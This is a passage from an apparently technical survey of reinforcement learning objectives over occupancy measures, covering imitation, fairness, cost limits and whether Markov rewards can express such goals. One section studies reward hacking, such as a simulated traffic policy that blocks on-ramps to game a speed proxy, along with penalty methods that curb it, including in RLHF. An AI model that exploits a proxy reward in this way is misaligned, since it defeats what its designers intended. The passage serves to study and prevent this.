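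Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and lies between 0 and ln 2. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the objective as minimising JS(d, d_E) − λH(π), where λ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. In the two-room example, the divergence from the 70% expert, measured over states, is 0.106 for always going left and 0.308 for always going right. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL outperformed competing methods by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks.

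The entropy bonus slightly changes what the learner imitates. The divergence is at its minimum at p = 0.7, so a small move towards 1/2 barely increases it while raising the entropy, and the optimum lies somewhat below 0.7. For the same reason, a learner with this bonus randomises a little even when the expert never does. Without the bonus, the optimum is a corner exactly when d_E is a corner. In practice d_E is an estimate, which can be a corner by chance even if the expert randomises. If an expert goes left 70% of the time, five demonstrations will all go left with probability about 17%, and a learner matching them would never go right.

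### Staying close to a trusted policy

Matching can also serve as a safeguard. Designers often optimise a proxy reward that only approximates what they want, and the agent may exploit the difference. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define this reward hacking relative to an existing base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives less true reward than the base policy earns. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two correlate under normal driving, but the optimised policy has autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

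Their remedy is to maximise

(expected proxy reward) − λ √χ²(d‖d₀), where χ²(d‖d₀) = Σ d(s,a)² / d₀(s,a) − 1

and d₀ is the base policy's occupancy measure. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward that rises with the proxy reward and falls with this divergence. The bound implies λ = σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two rewards and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy, both measured under the base policy. A better proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty.

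Instead, language model training usually penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states visited. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this misses the cumulative effect of small changes. In their glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step eventually leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

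In the environment where the agent can stay in state A or move permanently to state B, a small action-based KL penalty can accompany a much larger KL divergence between state occupancies. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that leaves A with probability 0.01 per step under the base policy spends about 50% of its discounted time there. Under a new policy that raises this probability to 0.1, it spends about 9%. The action-based KL penalty is only 0.013, because the policies differ only in A and the agent soon leaves A under the new policy. The KL divergence between the state occupancies is 0.39, about thirty times as large.

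They prefer χ² to KL because it grows much faster for state-action pairs that are rare under the base policy. The choice also affects whether the agent has to randomise. Suppose the base policy in the two-room example tosses a fair coin and the proxy reward is 1 per step in the left room. Then √χ² = |2p − 1|, and the objective is 0.9p − λ|2p − 1|. The best policy always goes left if λ is below 0.45 and is the base policy if λ is above 0.45. With a penalty of λ KL(d‖d₀), the optimum is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.9/λ)), which is 0.95 for λ = 0.3 and never reaches 1. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps every action that the base policy uses, so the optimum is a corner only if the base policy is deterministic. Under either penalty, a deterministic base policy allows no change, since any new action in a state it visits would make the divergence infinite.

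Laidlaw and colleagues tested traffic control, glucose control and three other environments. One was a pandemic simulation in which the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits political costs. Another was a small grid world in which a tomato-watering robot can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler. The last was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from human preferences. In that test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the χ² version of each penalty at its best strength.

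| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not tested |

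Policies trained without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every environment. The occupancy penalty was clearly better than the action penalty for glucose and in the grid world, but only slightly better in traffic. A version that compared only states scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than the action penalty. In the pandemic simulation, even the best penalty recovered little of what training on the true reward achieved. Choosing the best strength for each penalty requires knowing the true reward, which a designer in practice does not, although the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

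The two penalties are the same in RLHF because the standard setup treats a whole response as a single decision, so there are no later states whose distribution could shift. A χ² penalty still did slightly better in RLHF than the usual KL penalty, scoring 16.94 against 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ once developers train language models over several turns or with tools.

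*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) lists two other uses of the same form. For agents that learn only from recorded data, a KL penalty encourages an occupancy close to that of the fixed dataset. To model people with limited attention, a KL penalty encourages behaviour close to a low-effort habit.

### Diversity and fairness

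A designer may want several different ways of doing a task, for instance to have alternatives if conditions change. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train a set of policies to maximise

½ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖μ(πᵢ) − μ(πⱼ)‖², with j different from i,

while each policy must earn at least a fraction α of the best possible reward. This is feature matching with the sign reversed. Trained only to make a simulated figure stand, the set included standing on both legs, on either leg and with the legs spread. The experiments do not compare the method with earlier ones.

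With two policies and no reward requirement, the difference between them is greatest when both are at corners. In the two-room example, one policy always goes left and the other always goes right. A reward requirement can create a new corner, as a cost limit does. If going left earns the reward and α = 0.9, the most different pair is p = 1 and p = 0.9.

With three policies, the formula gives its highest score to a set containing a duplicate. Values of p of 0, 0 and 1 score 0.81, while 0, 1/2 and 1 score about 0.61. A second objective in the same paper avoids this by giving each policy its highest score at a chosen distance from its nearest neighbour. If that distance is half the distance between the two deterministic policies, the best set is the evenly spaced one, and its middle policy has to randomise.

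Fairness objectives compare people's expected rewards. In *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) study platforms, such as taxi services, that weigh their own expected reward against a welfare function of the participants' expected rewards. The welfare function must be concave, must not fall when a participant gains, and must not change when participants swap rewards. Examples are the lowest expected reward of any participant and the generalised Gini function, a weighted average that gives the most weight to the worst-off participant.

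Suppose one person benefits from each step in the left room and another from each step in the right. Their normalised expected rewards are 0.9p and 0.9(1 − p), which always total 0.9. The lower of the two is 0 under either deterministic policy and 0.45 under a coin toss (p = 1/2). With Gini weights of 2/3 on the lower reward and 1/3 on the higher, a deterministic policy scores 0.3 and the coin toss 0.45. The coin toss is fair only in expectation, because in each run one of the two people gets nothing.

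A deterministic policy is enough if some choice serves everyone equally well. Tu and colleagues prove that when participants are interchangeable, the platform only needs to maximise a combination of its own reward and the participants' average reward, provided that its policy treats all of them alike. Their method sets how many participants take each action, then assigns the actions at random without favouring anyone.

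### General utilities and the loss of convexity

Bagatella and colleagues use the term general utility for any objective that is a differentiable function of the occupancy measure, convex or not. Stationary policies still suffice without convexity, but the designer mainly loses the ability to find the optimum and to verify that it is one.

Suppose a known bad policy in the two-room example goes left 40% of the time, and the agent should behave as differently from it as possible. One possible objective is to maximise (0.9p − 0.36)², which is 0.292 at p = 1 and has a second, lower peak of 0.130 at p = 0. An agent that starts at p = 0.3 and makes small improvements ends up at p = 0, where no small change helps. This cannot happen with a concave objective, because any point that no small step within the polytope can improve is a global maximum.

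Both peaks are corners, so losing convexity doesn't necessarily lead to more randomisation. When the agent maximises a convex function, as here, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but an algorithm may have to compare very many corners to find it. Other general utilities have randomised optima, as the three evenly spaced policies show.

When the objective is concave, any average of two optimal occupancy measures is optimal, but that also fails here. If the bad policy had gone left half the time, always going left and always going right would be equally good ways to avoid it, and their average would be the bad policy itself. This matters for Zahavy and colleagues' method for convex objectives, which trains a sequence of policies and returns their average. When the function is not convex, they guarantee only a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value.

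Bagatella and colleagues train a large family of random policies in advance, then search it once they know the objective. They prove that, if training is exact, then for every differentiable utility the family contains a policy arbitrarily close to optimal. The proof does not show how to find that policy, and exact search is generally intractable, so they use an approximate search.

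## Why no fixed reward function singles out these solutions

A designer who knows what the best policy looks like might hope to write down a Markov reward that produces it, and then run any standard algorithm. Whether this is possible depends on how closely the reward has to match the original objective. There are three possible requirements, each stricter than the one before:

- A reward supports a solution if that solution is among the reward's optimal policies.
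- A reward singles out the solutions if its optimal policies are exactly those of the objective.
- A reward reproduces the ranking if it puts all policies in the same order as the objective, including ties.

A supporting reward is easy to find, but for cost limits, exploration and imitation, often no reward meets either of the stricter requirements.

### Supporting a solution

Let F be a differentiable objective and d* an occupancy measure that maximises it. The polytope contains the straight line from d* to any other achievable occupancy measure d. Since F cannot rise at the start of that line, its gradient ∇F satisfies

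∇F(d*) · (d − d*) ≤ 0 for every achievable d.

If we use the gradient of F at d* as the reward, no policy earns more than one whose visitation distribution is d*. This holds whether or not F is concave.

In the two-room example, state entropy is highest at p = 1/2, where the occupancies are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The gradient for a state is −ln d(s) − 1, which gives a reward of 1.30 in the start state and −0.20 in each room. Going left half the time is optimal under this reward, but so is every other policy, because both rooms give the same reward. In imitation, if the learner can match the expert's features exactly, the gradient of the squared distance at the match is zero for every state-action pair. Every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so requiring only that a reward support the solution is a weak requirement.

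### The optimal policies fill a face of the polytope

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum on a face, which may be a corner, an edge, a higher-dimensional side or the whole polytope. Every face contains a corner. To prove this for occupancy measures, let M be the highest expected reward under r, and let d be any occupancy measure that achieves it.

1. Every occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, so d = Σ wᵢ dᵢ, with positive weights that sum to 1.
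2. Expected reward is linear, so M = Σ wᵢ (r · dᵢ).
3. No term r · dᵢ exceeds M. If one of them were below M, the average would be below M as well, so they all equal M.

Every deterministic policy that contributes to the average is therefore optimal too. If an optimal d is not a corner, at least two corners are also optimal, as is every point between them. A reward's optimal set is thus either a single corner or an infinite set containing several corners. If no deterministic policy is optimal for an objective, its optimal set contains no corners, so no reward singles out its solutions. Zahavy and colleagues state a lemma that for some environment and some convex objective, no stationary reward has exactly the same optima, and they use entropy as their example. Changing the discount factor does not help, because the argument works for each one separately.

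A fixed reward can fail to single out the solutions even when some deterministic policy is optimal. For the guard who patrols a ring of rooms and wants to spend equal long-run time in each, walking clockwise forever is optimal, and so is walking anticlockwise forever. A reward that singles out the solutions must make both optimal, with the same average reward g per step. The guard could also shuttle between two neighbouring rooms. Across all neighbouring pairs, the shuttles use every clockwise and every anticlockwise move equally often, so the mean of their average rewards is g. No shuttle can earn more than the optimal g, so each earns exactly g. Shuttling between two rooms is therefore optimal under the reward, although it never visits the other rooms.

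*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes exactly which sets of policies can be the optimal set of some reward. Each state must have a nonempty list of permitted actions, and the set must contain exactly the policies that use only those actions. Any choice of lists is possible, since a designer can give reward 0 to permitted actions and −1 to the rest. A reward can therefore make any deterministic policy uniquely optimal, but not the policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The description is exact if "optimal" means optimal from every state. If only the value from the start counts, a policy's actions in states it never reaches make no difference.

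In the two-room example, under any fixed reward, either "left" is the only optimal policy, "right" is the only optimal policy, or every policy is optimal. An entropy bonus can make a value of p between 0 and 1 uniquely optimal, but the bonus depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it is not a Markov reward.

### Why the right price on cost does not recover the policy

For a constrained MDP, the obvious candidate is the reward minus w times the cost, which is a form of scalarisation. Each step in the left room then gives a reward of 1 − w and every other step gives 0, so the normalised value is 0.9p(1 − w). The best policy is p = 1 if w is below 1 and p = 0 if w is above 1. At w = 1, every policy is optimal. If the limit on expected cost is 0.45, the solution is p = 1/2, but no value of w makes this the only optimal policy. The optimal policy at w = 0.99 incurs twice the permitted cost,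 and the one at w = 1.01 receives no reward.

The price of 1 is still correct in one sense. Consider the Lagrangian, which adds to the reward a payment for any unused part of the limit and a charge for any excess:

L(p, w) = 0.9p + w(0.45 − 0.9p).

If the agent chooses the best p for a given w, L is the larger of 0.9 − 0.45w and 0.45w. This maximum is lowest at w = 1, the optimal Lagrange multiplier, where it equals 0.45. That is also the highest reward the agent can earn within the limit, but the multiplier does not determine which policy earns it.

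*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the right multiplier reduces a CMDP to an ordinary MDP the "scalarization fallacy". The CMDP's solution maximises the scalarised reward, but whenever that solution has to randomise, infinitely many other policies maximise it too. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the even strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Likewise, the agent needs a policy for which no later change in the multiplier could lower L. If p is above 1/2, raising the multiplier lowers L without limit. If p is below 1/2, setting the multiplier to zero makes L equal 0.9p, which is less than 0.45. At p = 1/2, L is 0.45 for every multiplier.

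The penalized reward doesn't specify the cost limit. In this example, every limit strictly between 0 and 0.9 has the same multiplier. Limits of 0.1 and 0.8 require going left with probability 1/9 and 8/9, yet both lead to a reward of zero everywhere. A designer who knows which deterministic policies tie can mix them so that the expected cost equals the limit, but this requires using the limit separately from the reward. A penalized reward is sufficient when a single deterministic policy solves the constrained problem and some multiplier makes it strictly better than the rest. In this example, this holds if the limit is above 0.9, where any multiplier below 1 works, or if it is exactly 0, where any multiplier above 1 works.

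The same problem affects convex objectives in general. Zahavy and colleagues rewrite a convex objective f as

f(d) = max over λ of [λ · d − f*(λ)],

where f*, the Fenchel conjugate of f, is the largest value of λ · y − f(y) over all vectors y. For a fixed λ, minimising over d is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ. One might hope to find the best λ and solve that problem once, but their lemma rules this out in general. For entropy in the two-room example, the best λ gives both rooms the same reward, and every policy ties.

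### Tasks as sets of acceptable policies

The results so far start from an objective function. Abel and colleagues start from what a designer might ask for, and consider only deterministic policies in finite environments. They define a task in three ways:

- a nonempty set of acceptable policies
- a partial ordering of policies, which a reward expresses if the policies' values from the start state follow it
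- a partial ordering of runs of a fixed length, which a reward expresses if the runs' discounted rewards follow it.

On the strict reading, a reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if it makes all of them optimal and every other deterministic policy worse. On a looser reading, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

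They prove that each kind of task has instances that no Markov reward can express, and give two examples for sets of policies. In the first, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and the designer accepts only one of them. Both policies have the same occupancy measure, so no function of it, linear or not, can distinguish them.

In the second example, the agent alternates between two states and can take action a or b in each. The policy "ab" takes a in the first state and b in the second. The designer wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state, so ab and ba are acceptable while aa and bb are not. If ab is optimal, then a is an optimal action in the first state and b in the second. If ba is also optimal, both actions are optimal in both states, so aa and bb must be optimal too. Abel and colleagues call this an entailment. Changing the transition probabilities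 or the discount factor does not remove it.

The four policies in this example form 15 nonempty sets. On the strict reading, a reward can express 9 of them, one for each choice of permitted actions in the two states. On the looser reading, it can express 13, all except {ab, ba} and {aa, bb}. The four extra sets are those with three policies. For instance, a reward of 1 for action a and 0 for action b puts aa, ab and ba above bb, but no reward can make those three equal without making bb equal to them too.

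Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a reward exists and, if so, finds one. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the discounted visitation frequencies of the acceptable and fringe policies. Each policy's value is then a linear function of the unknown rewards.
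3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return the reward. Otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

Checking the fringe is enough because a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, can turn any policy into an optimal one. A series that starts at an acceptable policy cannot reach an unacceptable one, since it would have to pass through the fringe, where every policy is worse than the acceptable ones, so the optimal policy is acceptable. A series that starts at an unacceptable policy outside the fringe must pass through the fringe to reach the optimal policy, so the starting policy is no better than some fringe policy. With ten states and two actions, a single acceptable policy has only 10 fringe policies to check out of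 1,023 alternatives.

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description, though a full ordering of policies can itself be exponentially long. It also requires rewards that can take infinitely many values. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with only finitely many reward values is NP-hard. They can extend the method to find one reward for several environments, but a task expressible in each environment separately may have no reward that works in all of them.

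They ran the algorithm on small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments chosen.

These results do not cover stochastic optima. The two-room example has only two deterministic policies, and a suitable reward can express any set or ordering of them, but no reward singles out the stochastic policy p = 1/2.

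### Several rewards with thresholds

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) studies which tasks several reward functions can express together. A task here is a finite set of good policies and a finite set of bad ones, and both sets may include stochastic stationary policies. Each reward function is paired with a lower bound on its expected value. The reward functions express the task if every good policy meets all the bounds and every bad policy violates at least one. The bounds are the constraints of a CMDP that has no objective to maximise.

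Each bound cuts the space of occupancy measures with a hyperplane. A suitable set of rewards exists if and only if no bad policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the good policies' occupancy measures. The set never needs more rewards than there are bad policies. A single reward with a threshold is enough if and only if no weighted average of the good policies' occupancy measures equals a weighted average of the bad policies' occupancy measures, which is a stricter condition.

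In the two-room example, suppose p = 1/2 is good while p = 0 and p = 1 are bad. One reward cannot separate the good policy from the bad ones because the good policy lies between them, but two bounds can, for instance by requiring the agent to spend at least 0.4 and at most 0.5 of its time in the left room. If instead p = 0 and p = 1 are good and p = 1/2 is bad, no number of rewards is enough. A designer therefore cannot use bounds on expected rewards to allow either room while forbidding a coin toss between them.

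Deterministic policies are easier to separate. A bad deterministic policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope, so it cannot be an average of good policies' occupancy measures unless they equal it. Miura concludes that every task made up of deterministic policies is expressible, provided that no good policy shares its occupancy measure with a bad one. For example, Miura expresses the task of using each action in exactly one state, with a discount factor of 0.9, by requiring the discounted number of uses of one action to lie between 2 and 8. If the agent alternates between the states, this number is 5.26 or 4.74 for the two good policies and 10 or 0 for the bad ones.

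The bounds separate only the policies on the two lists. A policy that picks actions by coin toss in both states also meets the bounds, because it uses the action 5 times in expectation. Any bounds that admit both good policies must also admit such a policy, because the set of occupancy measures that meet the bounds is convex.

### Tasks as rankings of all policies

A reward can single out the right policy and still rank the others wrongly. In a version of the two-room example with a third room, an expert always goes to the first room, and the learner minimises the squared distance between its state occupancy and the expert's. A reward of 1 per step in the first room singles out the expert's policy. A policy that divides its choices equally between the first and second rooms has a squared distance of 0.405, as does one that divides them equally between the first and third. An even mixture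 of these two policies is closer to the expert, at 0.304. A reward that reproduced this ranking would have to give the two policies equal value, but it would then give their mixture the same value too, so no reward can reproduce the ranking.

Skalse and Abate use this strictest requirement because training rarely finds an optimal policy in a complex environment, so a reward also has to rank suboptimal policies correctly. They define a task as an ordering of all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, based on their expected values under k given rewards. They prove that, for a fixed environment and discount factor, a single Markov reward can reproduce this ordering if and only if some weighted sum of the k rewards does.

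The proof uses the fact that two policies with equal values under all k rewards must be ranked equally, so they must also have equal values under the single reward. This implication extends from achievable occupancy measures to the whole affine space they span, so the single reward's value must be a linear combination of the k values. The set of achievable occupancy measures is a closed polytope, not an open set as Skalse and Abate state for this step, but the argument only requires a point in its interior, so the theorem still holds.

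One of their applications is a constrained objective. Policies that violate the constraint rank below all others, and they rank higher the closer they come to meeting it. Policies that meet the constraint are ranked by a second reward. No single reward reproduces this ordering unless the two rewards rank policies identically, every policy meets the constraint, or no policy does. In the two-room example with a limit of 0.45, policies rank higher as p increases from 0 to 1/2. Beyond 1/2, they rank below the policy with p = 0, and they continue to fall as p increases to 1. Under any Markov reward, however, the value rises steadily with p, falls steadily or stays constant.

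They reach the same conclusion for maximising the lowest of several expected rewards, except where one reward is always the lowest. A Markov reward fails here because the policy may have to randomise. The policy doesn't need memory, since the objective is defined on expected values and a stationary policy is always enough. They suggest that memory can be required because the best action may depend on the rewards collected so far, but that would be true of an objective based on the totals in each run.

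Risk aversion is usually modelled by applying a concave function to a run's total reward. The same paper shows that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a total equal to this transformed total on every conceivable run. It also considers instructions that depend on what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start state". A reward can express such an instruction in one known environment, but the same reward may be wrong in another.

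*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives. It too defines a task as an ordering of all stationary policies, including stochastic ones. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering that the other can. Many pairs are incomparable. For example, long-run average reward and linear temporal logic, which states conditions such as "eventually reach the goal", can each express a task that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are all intractable to optimise in general.

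Functions of the occupancy measure rank high by this definition. A stationary policy's occupancy measure determines the policy's action probabilities in every state it reaches, and these determine the probabilities of all possible runs. In a given environment, any numerical score that depends only on the distribution over runs is therefore a function of the occupancy measure. Such scores include long-run average reward, risk-averse scores and the probability that a run satisfies a logical formula, although the resulting function may be neither convex nor concave. This does not hold for policies with memory, because their occupancy measures do not determine the distribution over their runs.

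## The view that every coherent goal is a reward

When no fixed reward singles out the solutions to a goal, the goal itself may be incoherent. Bowling and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They set out five conditions on a designer's preferences and prove that a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if all five hold. Four of the conditions are standard requirements of rational choice, and a limit on expected cost violates two of them.

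### Five axioms and a theorem

Bowling and colleagues start from a designer's preferences over what happens rather than over policies. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a lottery is a probability distribution over histories. The designer's preferences between lotteries don't depend on the environment, which only determines the lotteries the agent can bring about. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its lottery over the histories so far is always at least as good as the other policy's.

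The first four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its modern form in the 1940s:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B if and only if this remains true after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery C.
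- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with an example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The two flips differ only on heads, so the chocolate should not affect the preference.

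Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on histories whose expected value ranks all lotteries. The change in u at each step could then serve as a reward, but it could depend on the entire history. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same transition t (one observation and one action) in front of two lotteries A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

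This can be stated without assuming a numerical scale by using mixtures. If t·A means A with t in front, the axiom requires that a mixture of t·A and B in the ratio 1 : γ(t) be exactly as good as a mixture of t·B and A in the same ratio. When γ(t) = 1, someone with an equal chance of A and B does not mind which of them the extra step t delays.

The reward follows in three steps:

1. The first four axioms provide a utility function, and the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities. The fifth axiom then becomes u(t·A) + γ(t) u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t) u(A).
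2. Moving terms across gives u(t·A) − γ(t) u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t) u(B). This difference is the same whatever follows t, so it depends only on t. Call it r(t).
3. For every history h, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h). Applying this repeatedly, with a utility of 0 for the empty history, turns u into a discounted sum of Markov rewards.

Conversely, any such sum satisfies all five axioms. Because the discount may vary between transitions, the theorem covers constant discounting, undiscounted episodes and long-run averages. It builds on *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, in which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) derived a reward and a multiplier on future utility from the assumption that a shared past never changes the ranking of possible futures.

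Since the theorem is an equivalence, anyone with a goal that no Markov reward represents must reject one of the axioms or the way Bowling and colleagues set up the problem. For example, Abel and colleagues describe two tasks that no Markov reward can express. One distinguishes between policies that produce identical lotteries, and the other violates temporal γ-indifference.

### How a cost limit violates independence and continuity

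In the two-room example with a limit of 0.45, suppose the designer ranks every policy that meets the limit above every policy that breaks it, and ranks those that meet it by reward. Going right for sure has no cost and no reward. Going left for sure costs 0.9, so the designer prefers right. Now mix each option equally with "right". The first option is unchanged and still earns nothing. The second becomes a coin toss with an expected cost of 0.45 and a reward of 0.45, which meets the limit and is better. The preference has reversed, which independence forbids. (Runs in this example never end, whereas the axioms concern finite histories, but the reversal also occurs if all runs stop after eight steps or more.)

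A strict preference for the coin toss over both sure options is enough to violate independence, however the designer ranks policies that break the limit. If right is at least as good as left, independence preserves that ranking when each is mixed equally with right. Right is then at least as good as the coin toss, which contradicts the strict preference. The same argument applies, with the roles swapped, if left is at least as good as right.

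Continuity fails because no mixture of the coin toss and left is exactly as good as right. Continuity requires such a mixture, since the coin toss is better than right and right is better than left. With weight q on the coin toss, the agent goes left with probability 1 − q/2. For every q below 1, this exceeds 1/2, so the mixture breaks the limit and is worse than right. At q = 1, the mixture is the coin toss itself, which meets the limit and is better than right.

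Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both violations with four histories and two rewards. In their continuity example, they mistakenly count a history as breaking the constraint, although its secondary reward is 1 and the minimum is 0. The argument works if they use a history with a secondary reward of −1 instead.

On this view, a CMDP is a faulty statement of a goal, so it is not a counterexample to the reward hypothesis. The fault is easiest to see if the coin toss happens first, with heads sending the agent right and tails letting the designer choose. Before the toss, the designer wants the agent to go left on tails, because the expected cost of 0.45 is within the limit. After tails, a designer who applies the same limit to what can still happen wants the agent to go right, because left now costs 0.9, which is over the limit. The only change is that heads, which led to the same result under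 either plan, did not come up. To stick to the original plan, the designer has to give credit for the cost that heads would have avoided.

A defender of the view can also question the purpose of the limit. The agent should always go to the left room if the reward there is worth a cost of 0.9, and never go there otherwise. A limit of 0.45 may be a substitute for a penalty on damage or for an aversion to large losses in a single run, and the designer should then state that penalty or aversion directly.

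### What adding memory can repair

State augmentation is the usual remedy for a goal that no Markov reward expresses. It works when the goal already assigns a utility to each run and violates only temporal γ-indifference. Abel and colleagues' task of using each action in exactly one of two alternating states becomes expressible if the state records the previous action, so that the designer can reward every change of action. Skalse and Abate found that Markov rewards generally cannot express risk aversion that applies a concave function to a run's total reward. Expressing it requires the state to record the total so far. If the utility of a total is its square root and there is no discounting, the new reward is 1 for the first unit and √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for the second.

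A limit on each episode's total cost can be handled in a similar way. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider maximising one objective subject to a second reaching a threshold by the end of an episode. The second total may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so in their scheme a program outside the agent tracks both totals and gives a reward only at the last step. This expresses the goal as a reward, but the agent gets no feedback before then.

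Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. Its score is the mean total minus a multiple of the total's variance. If the multiple is large, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so it has to remember the first number. They recommend augmentation to supply that memory, which lets a reward make the best policy uniquely optimal. The reward still cannot reproduce the ranking of all policies, because the score also violates independence. Suppose the multiple is 4. A sure total of 1 scores 1 and a sure total of 0 scores 0, but an even chance of each scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. Mixing each sure total equally with a sure 0 therefore gives scores of −0.5 and 0, which reverses the preference, as in the two-room example.

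For a limit on expected cost, memory does not recover even the best policy. The two-room example has only two possible runs. Whatever the state records about a run, a reward on the enlarged state gives each run a fixed utility U, so the expected utility is

p U(left) + (1 − p) U(right).

This is linear in p, so the coin toss can still at best tie with every other policy. If the state records the cost so far, an agent in the left room knows how much cost it has incurred. But that cost is acceptable because other runs incur less, and the agent's history contains no information about those runs.

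A designer can get around this by adding a coin toss to the state and rewarding the agent for going left on heads and right on tails. The optimal policy is then unique and has an expected cost of 0.45. More generally, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, a reward of +1 for the action that a desired policy prescribes and −1 for any other always produces that policy. But the designer has to solve the CMDP before writing such a reward, and the ranking of policies is still wrong. Going left on tails and right on heads also satisfies the limit, yet earns the lowest possible reward.

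The designer may also observe more than the agent does, and Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. If the designer's history covers 1,000 agents, "no more than 500 go left" becomes a condition on a single history, which a utility function can express. But this is a different goal, because it limits the actual number of agents that go left. If every agent tossed its own fair coin, more than 500 would go left about 49% of the time. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to the state is also different, because the multiplier's value depends on the results of many runs.

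### Limits as external rules

The axioms constrain how a designer ranks lotteries, not which lotteries are allowed. A factory owner might want as much output as possible while the law caps average emissions. In the two-room example, a designer in this position ranks policies by reward alone and prefers left to right. This ranking satisfies all five axioms. The law rules out every policy with p above 1/2, and the best remaining policy is the coin toss. There is no reversal because the designer never ranked right above left.

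If this reply is right, the theorem still holds, but a reward does not fully specify the task, since an agent trained on the owner's reward alone would always go left. A defender could answer that environments always restrict the available lotteries, and that the law is one more restriction. A designer could rebuild the environment so that an attempt to go left succeeds only half the time, but would again need to know the solution first. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* similarly calls the hypothesis limiting unless the problem has no such constraints.

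Biology may supply limits of this kind. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept the theorem but argue that organisms violate its axioms. They note that body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, and so they see a drive as a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. For example, they use a CMDP to model an animal that gathers food while keeping risk within a survival budget. Lethal limits alone do not establish this model, because they apply to each animal's life, while a CMDP constrains an average over lives. An animal that traded risk of death against food at a fixed rate would satisfy the independence axiom, so the argument depends on how animals behave when the amount of food at stake changes.

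### Caring about the distribution itself

A designer may also reject independence after considering what it implies. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued from modern utility theory that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to applying independence to social choices. Suppose only one of two people with equal claims can receive a benefit. Giving it to either person for certain is equally good, so independence implies that tossing a coin between them is no better. Diamond held that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

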